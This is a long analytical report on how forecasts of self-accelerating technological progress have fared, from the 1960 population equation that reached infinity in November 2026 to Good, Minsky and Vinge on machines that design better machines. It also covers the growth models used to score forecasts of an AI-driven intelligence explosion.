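# Forecasts of self-accelerating technological progress and their track record

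## What these forecasts claim and how they can be scored

Technological progress is self-accelerating when its results speed up further progress, so that the growth rate rises without extra inputs from outside. Forecasts of such progress are predictions that some technology will take over the research that improves it, and that progress will then speed up sharply. Since about 1960, scientists, engineers and forecasters have made them about human population, thinking machines, molecular factories and, most recently, AI systems that help build their successors.

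In the basic feedback loop, a better tool helps to make the next one. A precise lathe, for example, cuts truer screws and spindles, which a machinist can use to build a more precise lathe. Such loops are common. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of computer chips, which power the tools that engineers use to design better chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) says that most technologies arguably feed back on themselves in some way.

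A loop alone is therefore weak evidence of acceleration. In the machine shop, people still design the machines, and a better lathe does not increase the number of designers. The forecasters claim that machines will replace the designers too, so that each improvement also adds to the capacity for research. In AI, this is usually called recursive self-improvement, meaning that AI systems help build better AI systems, which then contribute more themselves. The term does not specify how fast this happens. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, applies it even to cases where the gains soon dwindle.

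### Three kinds of growth

Exponential growth multiplies a quantity by the same factor over equal periods. A technology that doubles every 12 months is about a thousand times better after ten years, but its growth rate is constant, so it has not accelerated in the sense used here.

In faster-than-exponential growth, the growth rate rises over time. Ord gives the example of a measure of intelligence that grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the month after. If that pattern continued, the measure would eventually overtake any exponential curve, but it would be finite on every date.

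A finite-time singularity is a more extreme case, in which a growth equation reaches infinity at a definite date. The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described one in 1985, and Ord retells it. Suppose digital researchers work to double computer speed and run on the computers they improve. The first doubling takes two years. The researchers then run twice as fast, so the second doubling takes one year, the third takes half a year, and the infinite series of doublings ends after four years.

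Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to reach infinity, as such an equation predicts; the usual view is that the equation stops matching reality before then. He also shows that the singularity is harder to reach than the algebra suggests, because each trip around a feedback loop takes time. If every round takes at least a week, there are at most 52 rounds in a year, and 52 finite gains make a finite total, however large each gain is. Growth can still be faster than exponential under that limit, but it can reach infinity in a finite time only if the length of each round shrinks towards zero quickly enough.

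Two forecasters can both predict an "intelligence explosion" and make claims that would need different evidence. Cunningham and colleagues define the term as AI capabilities going to infinity in finite time, while Chan and colleagues use it for a dramatic acceleration in which years of progress happen in months or less.

### The growth equation and its threshold

Most recent analyses start from an equation that goes back to the economist Charles Jones:

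dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of technology, dA/dt is the rate at which it improves, L is the amount of research labour and δ is a constant. The exponent λ accounts for duplicated effort. If λ is 0.6, twice as many researchers working at once produce only about 52% more progress. The exponent β accounts for ideas getting harder to find. If β is 0.5 and L stays constant, the percentage growth rate of A falls by about 29% each time A doubles.

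With a fixed number of researchers, progress therefore slows. At β = 0.5, if the first doubling takes 12 months, the second takes 17 and the third takes 24. A society has to keep adding researchers to keep growth steady, which is why Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, found that the long-run growth rate depends partly on population growth.

The ratio r = λ/β measures the returns to research effort. Technology grows at a steady rate when the gain from extra labour (λ times the growth rate of L) equals the slowdown from ideas getting harder to find (β times the growth rate of A). Technology then grows r times as fast as research labour. As Ho and Whitfill (2025) explain in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, r is 1 if doubling the research input doubles software efficiency, and 2 if doubling the input quadruples efficiency.

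If machines supply all the research labour and A is the efficiency of AI software, doubling A lets the same computers run twice as many automated researchers, so L grows in proportion to A. Substituting this into the equation gives a growth rate proportional to A^(λ−β). When λ is larger than β, r is above 1 and every improvement raises the growth rate. When r is 1, the growth rate stays constant, and when r is below 1, it falls even though machines do all the research.

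The three cases below show how much small differences matter. In each case, the first doubling takes 12 months and β = 0.5.

| | λ = 0.4 (r = 0.8) | λ = 0.5 (r = 1) | λ = 0.6 (r = 1.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second doubling | 12.9 months | 12 months | 11.2 months |
| Eleventh doubling | 24 months | 12 months | 6 months |
| Time for ten doublings | 13.9 years | 10 years | 7.5 years |
| Time for twenty doublings | 41.8 years | 20 years | 11.2 years |
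| Time for endless doublings | no limit | no limit | about 15 years |

At r = 1.2 each doubling takes about 7% less time than the last, so infinitely many doublings would fit into about 15 years. This is a finite-time singularity, though a far slower one than Solomonoff's. If r is 0.8 instead, each doubling takes about 7% longer than the last. The two cases are hard to tell apart in the early years, because three doublings take about 34 months at r = 1.2 and about 39 months at r = 0.8, and a modest error in measuring A would hide that difference. Chan and colleagues cite three estimates of r for fields of AI research, two of which have ranges that include values both above and below 1.

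Two simplifications are doubtful. Chan and colleagues point out that r must eventually fall below 1 as progress reaches computational and physical limits, so any acceleration will end. They also call the assumption that L grows in proportion to A potentially questionable when A means more capable systems and not merely cheaper ones. Tadepalli (2026) raises a related objection in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. The standard equation implies that enough first-year computer science students could outdo a leading AI researcher, which he finds implausible.

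### Five enabling conditions

An enabling condition is something that must hold before a forecast feedback loop can produce acceleration. The equation contains only some of these conditions. This report uses five enabling conditions to compare all the cases, from the population equation of 1960 to present-day AI laboratories.

1. The machine can do the research task. Cunningham and colleagues set the bar at improvements at least equivalent to those of human researchers, made autonomously and at equal cost. The cost matters, because a machine researcher dearer than a human one adds little. So does the share of the work that machines can do. In Tadepalli's model, with the value he uses for how well one research task can stand in for another, machines that can do half of the tasks raise total research at most about sixfold, even if their labour is unlimited.

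2. Its output improves the next machine. Success at general tasks may leave the work that actually holds up development untouched, and more research output may not yield better systems; *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats both links as open empirical questions. A machine may also excel at a part of the job with little left to gain. Cunningham and colleagues mention kernels, the low-level routines that run on a chip: if these already work at 50% efficiency, no amount of research can more than double it.

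3. Returns to research are high enough. In the fully automated loop this means r above 1.

4. No scarce or slow input holds the rest back. Such an input is a bottleneck. AI researchers need computing power for experiments as well as people or machines to think them up. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, show that if the one is a poor enough substitute for the other, total research effort has a ceiling that extra machine researchers cannot lift. Time can be the slow input: training a leading AI model can take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues. Ord finds it plausible that growth would speed up while the rounds of the loop get shorter and then settle into a new, faster exponential once they cannot shrink further.

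5. Investment continues. Someone has to pay for laboratories, factories and electricity until the loop earns its keep. Cunningham and colleagues describe how it might do so: better AI brings in more revenue, and the revenue buys more computing power. If the money comes from hopeful investors instead, progress may speed up for as long as they keep raising their stakes, but that is growth from an outside input.

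The fourth and fifth conditions are the easiest for forecasters to leave unstated, because neither is a property of the machine. The British mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow once machines could design better machines. Cunningham and colleagues reply that it may not follow if ideas become harder to find or a bottleneck constrains the feedback loop.

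### The scoring rule

Scoring a forecast fairly means judging separately whether its date was right, whether the mechanism worked as described, and which of its conditions held. For example, suppose an engineer predicts in 1970 that computers will write their own programs by 1990 and that computing will advance twice as fast from then on.

If people still write the programs after 1990, the engineer was wrong about the date. His claim that self-programming computers would speed up progress remains untested because its precondition was not met, so the missing speed-up is not evidence against it. If computers do write the programs and the feedback loop has had time to take effect, but computing still advances at its old pace, that is direct evidence against the mechanism. If computing does advance twice as fast, but only because governments have tripled their spending, the prediction of speed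 was correct but doesn't support the feedback loop.

A missing condition excuses a failed forecast only if the forecaster named it beforehand. Otherwise a defender could excuse any failure by finding some input that was scarce. If the forecaster said that one breakthrough would be enough, and it was not, the omission counts against the forecast, though the missing condition still helps to explain what went wrong.

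Many forecasts are hard to score, some because they are too vague. Even a clearly worded forecast can be right or wrong depending on the measure chosen. Ord gives the example of chess programs, whose progress is roughly linear in Elo points, the usual rating scale, but roughly exponential in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. A forecast of "acceleration" that doesn't name a scale can therefore be called correct on one scale even if it fails on another. Chan and colleagues leave a precise working definition of an intelligence explosion to future work.

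The period covered by a conditional forecast starts only when its condition is met. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) cites a survey of AI researchers in which the median respondent gave a 20% chance of explosive growth two years after the arrival of high-level machine intelligence. Nobody can score that answer until such intelligence arrives, and even afterwards a single outcome would be weak evidence of whether 20% was a good estimate. Forecasts with future dates also remain unresolved, even when they are on schedule so far, but one can check their early steps and whether their conditions are starting to be met.

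A forecast of a finite-time singularity is bound to fail if read literally, so checking whether the singularity arrived on the predicted date is uninformative. Ord's more useful standard is that the equation behind the forecast succeeds if it fits a substantial part of the path better than equally simple alternatives such as an exponential. Scorers can then check whether the growth rate kept rising as the equation required, and for how long.

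## The 1960 growth equation that reached infinity in November 2026

In November 1960 the journal *Science* carried a forecast that the human population would approach infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. Like forecasts of self-accelerating technology, it rested on a feedback loop, in which a larger population could cooperate better against hunger and disease and so support still more people. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) derived the date in *Doomsday* by fitting an equation to two thousand years of population estimates. Heinz von Foerster was a physicist at the University of Illinois and a leader in cybernetics, the study of systems that regulate themselves. Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot were his students.

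### From cooperation to a date

Population models usually assume that crowding slows growth, as it does for fruit flies in a milk bottle. Von Foerster and colleagues thought that this might not apply to people. Animals that cannot communicate compete with one another for food and space, but people can form coalitions, until the whole population resembles a single player in a game against nature. A larger coalition might hold off more hazards. The authors therefore let the growth rate rise with the population N:

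growth rate = a₀ × N^(1/k)

The solution is a curve that reaches infinity at a definite date. To find the constants, the authors collected 24 estimates of world population, running from the time of Christ to 1958, from encyclopaedias, almanacs and official yearbooks. The best fit was:

N = 1.79 × 10^11 / (2026.87 − year)^0.99

The equation's typical error was about 7%. With k at 0.99, the growth rate is almost proportional to the population, so a population twice as large grows at about twice the rate. Each doubling therefore takes about half of the time left before November 2026. The first takes 34 years from 1960, the second 17, and the third about eight.

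Von Foerster and his coauthors put the margin of error at five and a half years either way, so the data could not identify an exact day. The predicted date, November 13, was von Foerster's birthday, as Nautilus noted in *In 1960, Mathematicians Predicted that Earth's Population Would Reach Infinity* (2026).

"Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" supports the fit with a calculation that Charlemagne could have predicted the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. The curve fits early dates less well. It gives a population of about 95 million at the time of Christ, while most modern estimates are between 170 and 400 million. It also puts the first human being 200 billion years ago, about eight times the age that astronomers then gave the universe.

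### The equation against the population record

The table shows the equation's values for 1 January and United Nations estimates for 1 July, both in billions.

| Year | Equation | United Nations | Equation's error | Yearly growth the equation requires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 7% low | 1.5% |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 | 12% low | 1.9% |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 | 6% low | 2.7% |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 | 12% high | 3.7% |
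| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 | 3.4 times too high | 14% |

Mathematicians and demographers wrote to *Science* calling the work "ridiculous" and "manifestly absurd", according to SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026). But for three decades the actual population was larger than the equation predicted. The economist Javier Birchenall reviewed the forecast in *Science* in October 2026 and found, as quoted in Nautilus, that it consistently beat conventional projections, which kept underestimating growth in the 1960s and 1970s. Stuart Umpleby checked the forecast in 1987 in "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". According to SciTechDaily, population fell behind the forecast in about 1993, but Willms's *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* shows it still ahead in 1994. The two curves are so close in those years that a small revision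 to the population estimates changes the date when they cross.

These checks compared population sizes, but comparing growth rates would have exposed the failure much sooner. World population growth peaked in the early 1960s (DeGeurin, 2026, *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026*), at a little above 2% a year according to United Nations estimates. The equation required only about 1.5% at the time, so the population was growing faster than predicted. By about 1975 the real rate had fallen to roughly 1.9%, and the required rate had risen to the same level. After that the population grew more slowly than the equation required, although it stayed above the predicted size until the 1990s. When Umpleby found the population ahead of schedule, it was growing by about 1.8% a year and the equation required 2.5%.

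In 2020 the world's population actually grew by about 1%. When the equation reached infinity in November 2026, the world had about 8.3 billion people (DeGeurin's figure for October), and the population was growing by less than 1% a year.

A simple exponential would have predicted population after 1960 better than the equation did. Steady growth of 2% a year, close to the rate at the time, would have taken the 3.0 billion people of 1960 to 4.1 billion in 1975, 6.7 billion in 2000 and 9.9 billion in 2020. Each figure is closer to the actual population than the equation's. The equation's curve, a hyperbola, describes the long rise in growth rates before 1960, which no single exponential can, but it stopped being the better model soon after its publication.

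Even the long rise in population was less regular than the formula implies. Birchenall writes in Nautilus that an observer in 200 BC who extrapolated the growth of the Neolithic period, when farming began, would have expected today's population by about the year 1000.

### A warning with a condition attached

How seriously von Foerster meant the date is still in dispute. In 1960, *Time* described his equations as "earnest and scholarly". Luis Rocha, who discussed the paper with von Foerster, calls it tongue-in-cheek in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster’s “doomsday” equation* (2026). He says von Foerster wanted to show that past data cannot predict a system that adapts, and to persuade people to limit population before natural limits did. In *Dr. Doom and the Housewife* (2026), the historian Alan MacEachern describes the sensation that followed. Von Foerster's private papers, which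 MacEachern has read, show that his deadpan manner confused even von Foerster himself. He wrote a withering rebuttal to a letter in *Science* and learned at the last moment that the letter was a joke.

The forecast applied only if the population kept growing as it had over the previous two thousand years, a condition that von Foerster and colleagues stated in their subtitle. They ended by recommending that people cut the birth rate to about half, or a little over two children per family. The world birth rate is now slightly less than half its 1960 level, according to SciTechDaily. The condition therefore failed in the way they had hoped, so the missed date does not count against the forecast.

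The hypothesis that population growth depends on population size alone does not fit the record since 1975. The population has doubled and communication has improved enormously, yet the growth rate has more than halved.

### Kremer's loop of people and ideas

Von Foerster and colleagues did not specify what a larger coalition produces that a smaller one does not. In *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), the economist Michael Kremer proposed that it produces more ideas. In the simplest version of his model, each person is equally likely to invent something and everyone can use the invention, so technology improves at a rate proportional to the number of people. Better technology supports a larger population. Kremer assumed, following Malthus, that for most of history any rise in income led to more surviving children until income fell back to subsistence. Population therefore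 kept pace with technology, and the population growth rate rose in proportion to population size, as in the 1960 equation.

Kremer first compared population size with population growth over about a million years. Ord summarises the result as the growth rate rising roughly in proportion to the population. The evidence is suggestive at best, because the early figures are little more than guesses.

His other test used a natural experiment. When the ice sheets melted about 12,000 years ago, rising seas separated Eurasia and Africa from the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island, a small island near Tasmania. If more people produce more ideas, the regions that could hold the most people should have advanced fastest. By about 1500, Eurasia and Africa had the most advanced technology and the densest population, followed in order by the Americas, Australia and Tasmania. The inhabitants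 of Flinders Island had died out. The ranking matches the model, but five regions make a small sample, and they differed in climate and in the plants and animals that people could domesticate.

The loop requires that people produce ideas and that the gains from ideas produce more people. The second link broke in the industrial era. Technology began to improve faster than families could grow, so incomes rose above subsistence. Richer families then had fewer children, because more of their children survived, schooling made each child more expensive, and women who could earn wages gave up more by staying at home. Kremer included this change in a fuller version of his model, in which higher income raises population growth among the poor and lowers it among the rich.

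Global fertility has fallen from about 5.3 children per woman in 1963 to about 2.2 now (James, *In 1963, the average woman on Earth had about 5.3 children*, 2026). James also cites a United Nations projection that it will fall below the replacement level around 2050. IFLScience's *Has The World Already Dropped Below Replacement Fertility Rate?* (2026) suggests that it probably already has. Either way, extra output no longer leads to extra people in richer societies.

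### Later fits to world output

Output kept growing after the demographic change, so later forecasters looked for the pattern there. The economist Robin Hanson, in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), modeled two million years of estimated world output as a series of periods of steady exponential growth rather than one accelerating curve. His three modes were hunting, farming and industry, and each grew roughly a hundred times faster than the one before. If another switch followed the same pattern, the economy would double in days or weeks. Hanson thought this might happen within the next century, but called the evidence weak. There have been only two earlier switches, and the pattern does not identify what would cause a third.

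David Roodman revisited accelerating growth in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), written for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. He added random shocks to a growth equation and fitted it to estimates of world output from 10,000 BC to 2019. Unusually high growth in one century raises the starting point for the next, so the effects of the shocks accumulate and the model produces a range of possible futures. In the median one, output reaches infinity in 2047.

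Roodman did not expect that to happen. He read the infinity as a sign that the human economy is unstable and could surge or collapse, and he considered AI the most plausible route to a surge. He also reported that growth in recent decades had been slower than his model predicted. Population growth similarly fell below the 1960 equation's forecast from the mid-1970s, well before the population itself did.

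Neither fit is fully independent of the population data. Nobody recorded world output in ancient times, so economists estimate it largely by multiplying a guess at the population by a near-subsistence income per person. A curve that fits population will therefore also tend to fit output over most of the period.

### AI in place of the missing people

Alexander (2019), in *1960*, argues that slower population growth prevented the singularity and that AI could make it possible again, because spending on AI can add researchers without adding people. If machines produce the ideas, the feedback between ideas and economic growth no longer depends on how many children people want.

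AI would also loosen a biological limit on growth. About a quarter of the world's people are women of childbearing age. If they all gave birth every year and nobody died, the population would grow by about 25% a year, and the 1960 equation required faster growth than that from late 2022. Ord calls the time needed to go once around a feedback loop its generation time, which for people is roughly a human generation. Copying an AI system takes far less time than raising a researcher, although training a better system still takes months.

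This answers the demographic half of the problem, but the supply of ideas had weakened too. Kremer's simplest model implies that technology should now improve almost three times as fast as in 1960, because the population is almost three times as large, but this has not happened in the leading economies. Jones made a similar objection in a 1995 paper, noting that the number of American scientists and engineers in research had risen about fivefold since 1950 without any lasting rise in productivity growth. His evidence is hard to reconcile with the 1960 fit, which corresponds to λ = 1 and β = 0 in the growth equation, meaning that researchers never duplicate one another's work and ideas never get harder to find.

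Replacing people with machines does not make ideas easier to find, so a revived feedback loop would still need r above 1. Data on the long rise in human population cannot show whether AI research meets that condition, because they cover different researchers working on different problems.

The comparison with population also leaves out a possibility that favours the AI argument, which is that machines might become more able as well as more numerous. Ord notes that models in which AI software only becomes more efficient describe a "labour explosion", meaning ever more researchers of the same ability. This is close to Kremer's model, in which progress speeds up only because there are more people. Ord treats these AI models as something of a lower bound because they omit gains in ability.

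World output still grows by about 3% a year, so the loop has not visibly restarted at the scale Roodman modelled. This is weak evidence against Alexander's argument, because people still direct most research and the substitution he describes is incomplete. Nordhaus tests for earlier signs in economic statistics. If AI systems took over the research and technology still did not grow faster, falling birth rates could no longer explain why.

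## Good, Minsky and Vinge on machines that design better machines

Five years after the population equation appeared, I. J. Good described a feedback loop that did not require population growth. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he expected people to build one kind of machine smarter than themselves, and those machines to design all later ones.

### Good's argument

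The argument takes only a few sentences:

1. An ultraintelligent machine can, by definition, far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
3. There would then be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.

Good added that this machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

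The third step does not follow from the first two. Suppose the first machine designs a successor 10% more capable than itself, the successor designs one 5% more capable, and each later gain is half the one before. Every machine designs a better one, but none is ever more than about 21% more capable than the first. In the growth equation, Good's conclusion holds only if r is above 1.

In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) argued that exceptional intelligence would cost little more than ordinary intelligence. He thought the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with the potential of a human baby would cost many times more, but one with the potential of the baby Newton would cost only a small percentage more than that. People could then educate the machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a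 larger and far more economical one.

Good used a similar idea in 1965 to answer B. V. Bowden, who had said on British television that nobody needed a machine as intelligent as a man, because it was easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good agreed that such a machine would be uneconomical, but thought that doubling the cost would probably make it ultraintelligent. Even if he was right, the cost of the first ultraintelligent machine does not determine whether further improvements get harder to find.

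In a note to the 1962 essay, Good wondered whether a brain with too many neurons might become impossible to organise, as a business or a country can be too large, but he preferred other explanations of why people are not cleverer. In an early version of the bottleneck objection, one of the book's editors added that some scientific problems might be so hard that even a very good artificial intelligence would take a long time to make progress on them.

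Good estimated that simulating all of a person's neurons would cost about $100 billion. He doubted that anyone could raise even a small part of the machine's true value before it existed, but hoped that impressive work by people and computers together would attract large grants from about 1980.

### The machine he expected, and when

Good expected the machine to contain a very large artificial neural network, a set of simple units whose connections grow stronger or weaker with experience. Electronic parts might work a million times faster than neurons, but far more of the brain works at once, so the machine would probably have to be "ultraparallel", with millions of units working together. To connect them, Good suggested giving many of them a tiny radio transmitter and receiver. Two nearby units would be connected if tuned to similar frequencies, and learning would sharpen the tuning.

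A teacher would train the machine much like a child, with positive and negative reinforcement. Each time a connection helped switch a unit on or off, it would have a small chance of becoming one step stronger, and if it went unused for long enough, a small chance of becoming one step weaker. The machine would also need a good command of ordinary language, so that people could teach it quickly and it could later teach them.

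Today's leading AI systems are very large neural networks that handle language fluently and run on highly parallel chips. They don't use the radios Good described, and they learn mainly by predicting huge amounts of text, with reinforcement added later. But Good was right about the broad design at a time when many researchers preferred to write rules of reasoning by hand.

Good's dates were much too early. Luke Muehlhauser collected them in a review of past AI forecasts for Open Philanthropy (Muehlhauser 2016). In 1959, Good guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, which gives a range from 1972 to 1989. In 1962 he guessed 1978, at a cost of about $500 million, give or take a factor of ten. In 1965 he thought it "more probable than not" that an ultraintelligent machine would exist within the twentieth century, and in 1970 he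 expected one in about 1994, plus or minus ten years. All four dates passed without the machine, which is stronger evidence of poor forecasting than a single miss at slightly better than even odds.

These failures leave Good's conditional claim untested, because the ultraintelligent machine it depends on never existed. In 1962 Good wrote that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, though he thought this unlikely. In that case, people would have machines that were "merely fantastically useful". They would quickly retrieve information, translate languages, and write music and poetry without much inspiration by the standards of gifted people. This is a fair description of the chatbots of the early 2020s.

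Good's 1962 essay gives a rough standard for judging what happens if the condition is ever met. He used "explosive" to mean far faster than any science had advanced before, and he expected "giant strides every month" in fields such as medicine.

Good's argument is less useful for judging machines that surpass people at some intellectual work but not all of it. He defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that surpasses people at every intellectual task, so his argument leaves out the tasks people still have to do, which in practice may be the ones that hold research back. His three steps do not cover the situation in 2026, when AI systems write much of the code in AI laboratories but people still choose the research priorities.

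### The forecast in *Life* magazine

A much bolder forecast appeared in the mass-circulation magazine *Life* in 1970. Darrach (1970), *Shaky, the first electronic person*, was an article about a robot at the Stanford Research Institute. It quoted Marvin Minsky of MIT, one of the founders of AI research, as saying that a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being would exist within three to eight years. The machine would be able to read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics. It would then educate itself with "fantastic speed", reach genius level in a few months and have "incalculable" powers a few months later. Other researchers told Darrach that 15 years was more likely, but he reported that all of them expected the machine to arrive.

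This loop starts with a much less intelligent machine than Good's. An average person cannot design a better computer, so the machine would first have to teach itself how. The article describes automated programming as a possible route. At Stanford, the geneticist Joshua Lederberg and the computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum were tired of writing a new program for each chemistry problem and had begun to teach a computer to write the programs itself. Lederberg believed the method would work in any field. Darrach wrote that researchers at MIT's Project MAC thought a computer able to program computers would soon lead to one that could design and build a far more intelligent computer, "and so on indefinitely". He gave no argument that writing programs would lead to designing better machines, or that the process would repeat.

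Minsky denied the quotation. Muehlhauser cites two histories of AI that say Minsky protested in writing after the article appeared, and an interview published in 1997 in which Minsky called the quotation "made up". In the interview, Minsky recalled agreeing with John McCarthy, another founder of the field, that an intelligent machine would take between four and four hundred years to build. Muehlhauser could trace Minsky's support for that view back only to 1981, so the memory may be unreliable.

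The article is unreliable. It misspells the name of the robot, Shakey, and calls Alan Turing "Ronald". It also claims that a suitably equipped Shakey could explore the moon alone for months, although one historian reports that the robot could barely get down a straight corridor. Bert Raphael, one of the project's leaders, said that many of the quotations were imaginary or completely out of context.

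Minsky did make an optimistic forecast in 1967, when he wrote that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation. He never disowned it in the sources Muehlhauser reviewed. That deadline also passed unmet, but it was decades away, and the sentence contains no prediction of runaway self-education. The *Life* forecast is best treated as widely read but of uncertain authorship. Its deadline had passed unmet by 1978, and its claim about what would happen next remained as untested as Good's.

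### Vinge's singularity

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer at San Diego State University, returned to Good's argument at a NASA-sponsored symposium in 1993. He predicted in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) that greater-than-human intelligence would arrive within thirty years and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He used "singularity" to mean a point beyond which existing models of the world no longer work, not a finite-time singularity in an equation.

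Vinge saw four routes to that point:

- Computers could become "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
- Large computer networks, together with their users, could wake up as a superhuman entity.
- The connection between people and computers could become so close that the users themselves would count as superhuman.
- Biologists could find ways to improve the human intellect.

Vinge called the human-centred routes intelligence amplification. He thought they were probably much easier than AI alone because, in people, evolution had already solved the hardest problems. His proposals included chess tournaments for teams of humans and computers, and direct links between nerves and electronics. He wrote that the Internet was progressing fastest of all and might bring about the singularity before anything else did. By 2026 AI had advanced much further than the other routes. The Internet contributed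 by supplying the text from which AI systems learn, a role Vinge did not describe.

Vinge argued by analogy with evolution. In natural selection, an idea is tested by whether the animals that rely on it survive. People can test ideas in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines that ran such simulations even faster would speed up progress again and create still more intelligent machines "on a still-shorter time scale". The analogy makes a single large acceleration plausible. Whether the acceleration continues depends on how much of the work is thinking, because a machine that thinks a thousand times faster still has to wait for a factory or a clinical trial.

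Vinge also doubted that speed alone would transform the world. He distinguished "weak superhumanity", a human-level mind running very fast, from "strong superhumanity", a mind of a different quality, and suggested that a dog's mind would not reach human insight even after a thousand years. Tadepalli makes much the same point about the standard growth equation in the objection about armies of first-year students.

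Vinge based his arrival date mainly on the steady improvement of computer hardware. He wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. His thirty-year forecast ran out in 2023, and no intelligence of the kind he described had appeared by then. As of October 2026, the 2030 date has not passed, so only the thirty-year forecast has failed.

### The signs of its approach, checked in 2026

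One sign Vinge expected as the singularity approached was that automation would take over higher and higher levels of work, until only a small elite did anything truly productive and technological unemployment became real. Automation has moved up to higher levels of work. Anthropic, for example, reported in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that its Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code it merged in May. Mass unemployment has not followed, and technological unemployment is at most beginning. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen reported in August 2026, under a title that begins "No Widespread Displacement", that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers.

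Another sign was that ideas would spread faster, and even radical ones would quickly become commonplace. Vinge thought the time this took had shrunk from decades to about eighteen months during his career, though he admitted that his own imagination might simply be fading. He offered no way to measure the change. His own subject did become commonplace, but slowly. In September 2026, 61 years after Good's paper and 33 after Vinge's, Axios reported that the United States and China had agreed to hold a "super intelligence" dialogue.

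He also expected other artists to share a problem that science-fiction writers already had. Their most careful extrapolations now led to a future they could not imagine, and it was only decades away instead of millions of years. His example was comic-book writers, who he said worried about how to impress readers once ordinary technology could produce any visible effect. AI image and video generators have made that worry real, but easily produced effects are not evidence that the future has become unpredictable.

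None of these signs measures the speed of research. Jobs could be automated, ideas could spread and artists could feel overtaken while technology improved at a constant rate, so the signs would be weak evidence of acceleration even if all of them had clearly appeared.

Vinge expected the arrival itself to be a surprise, perhaps even to the researchers who caused it, and that can be checked only afterwards.

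### How the singularity might fail

Vinge's forecast can be checked more precisely because he described how it could fail. He allowed that the philosophers who denied that machines could have minds might be right, or that the brain might be far more powerful than most people believed. At a 1992 workshop, most participants thought computers would match the brain's raw power in ten to forty years, but a minority suspected that single neurons did much more computing than usually assumed. If so, the computers of the time could have been up to ten billion times less powerful than the brain.

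If any of this was true, he expected hardware progress to level off in the early 2000s, because people would be unable to automate the increasingly complex work of designing chips. Computers would be very powerful, but nobody could improve them much further. He thought people would probably see this as a golden age, although it would also be the end of progress.

Hardware did not stall in this way. Processor clock speeds stopped climbing in the mid-2000s, but mainly because faster chips ran too hot. Manufacturers kept raising total computing power by putting more processors side by side.

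Fourteen years later, Vinge saw software, rather than hardware design, as the likely obstacle. In *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, Vinge (2007) still considered the singularity the most likely non-catastrophic future, but asked what people would see if nobody ever learned to write the necessary programs. Programming would remain a job for software engineers. Projects that tried to use more powerful hardware would fail more and more spectacularly, some so badly that no amount of money could hide it. Customers would then stop asking for better chips, manufacturers would slow down, and Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip, would fail even if physics still allowed it. Materials research would also stagnate, for lack of new computers. He called this period the "Age of Failed Dreams".

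This is also a feedback loop, but one that leads towards stagnation. By 2026 its early steps had not occurred. AI systems write a large share of new software at some companies, and demand for advanced chips is very high. Fortune reported in August 2026 that Nvidia's quarterly revenue had more than doubled in a year to $96 billion. This is good evidence against the failure Vinge described, but much weaker evidence for the singularity, because his two accounts leave out a third outcome, in which machines take over design and programming but progress continues at roughly its old pace. The growth equation predicts this third outcome when r is about 1.

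Vinge also sketched three scenarios for what might follow a failed singularity over thousands of years. In the first, nuclear confrontation returns and may destroy civilisation. In the second, a happier one, population declines peacefully and everyone reaches a high standard of living. He found the third, in which civilisations repeatedly collapse and recover, much more plausible than the second. He therefore recommended self-sufficient settlements beyond Earth and research into extending human life, since people who expected to live for centuries would plan that far ahead.

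In the talk, Vinge quoted "Edelson's Law", the claim that the number of important insights people fail to make grows exponentially. He blamed this on technology advancing faster than human minds could follow. If so, a shortage of human attention limits scientific progress, and slower technological change might give people time to catch up with what they had already collected.

### Collections of dated forecasts

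Vinge named exact years partly because a critic, Charles Platt, had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years. Armstrong and Sotala (2012) examined this kind of complaint systematically in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*. Researchers at the Singularity Institute, a non-profit concerned with advanced AI, had collected 257 predictions about AI made since 1950 from the literature. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI.

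Armstrong reduced each of the 95 forecasts to a single year. He took the midpoint of a range, or the year to which the forecaster gave a 50% chance. If a forecaster gave a date only for a weaker or a superhuman machine, Armstrong used that date unchanged. This method makes the forecasts comparable, but it mixes dates for machines of different ability.

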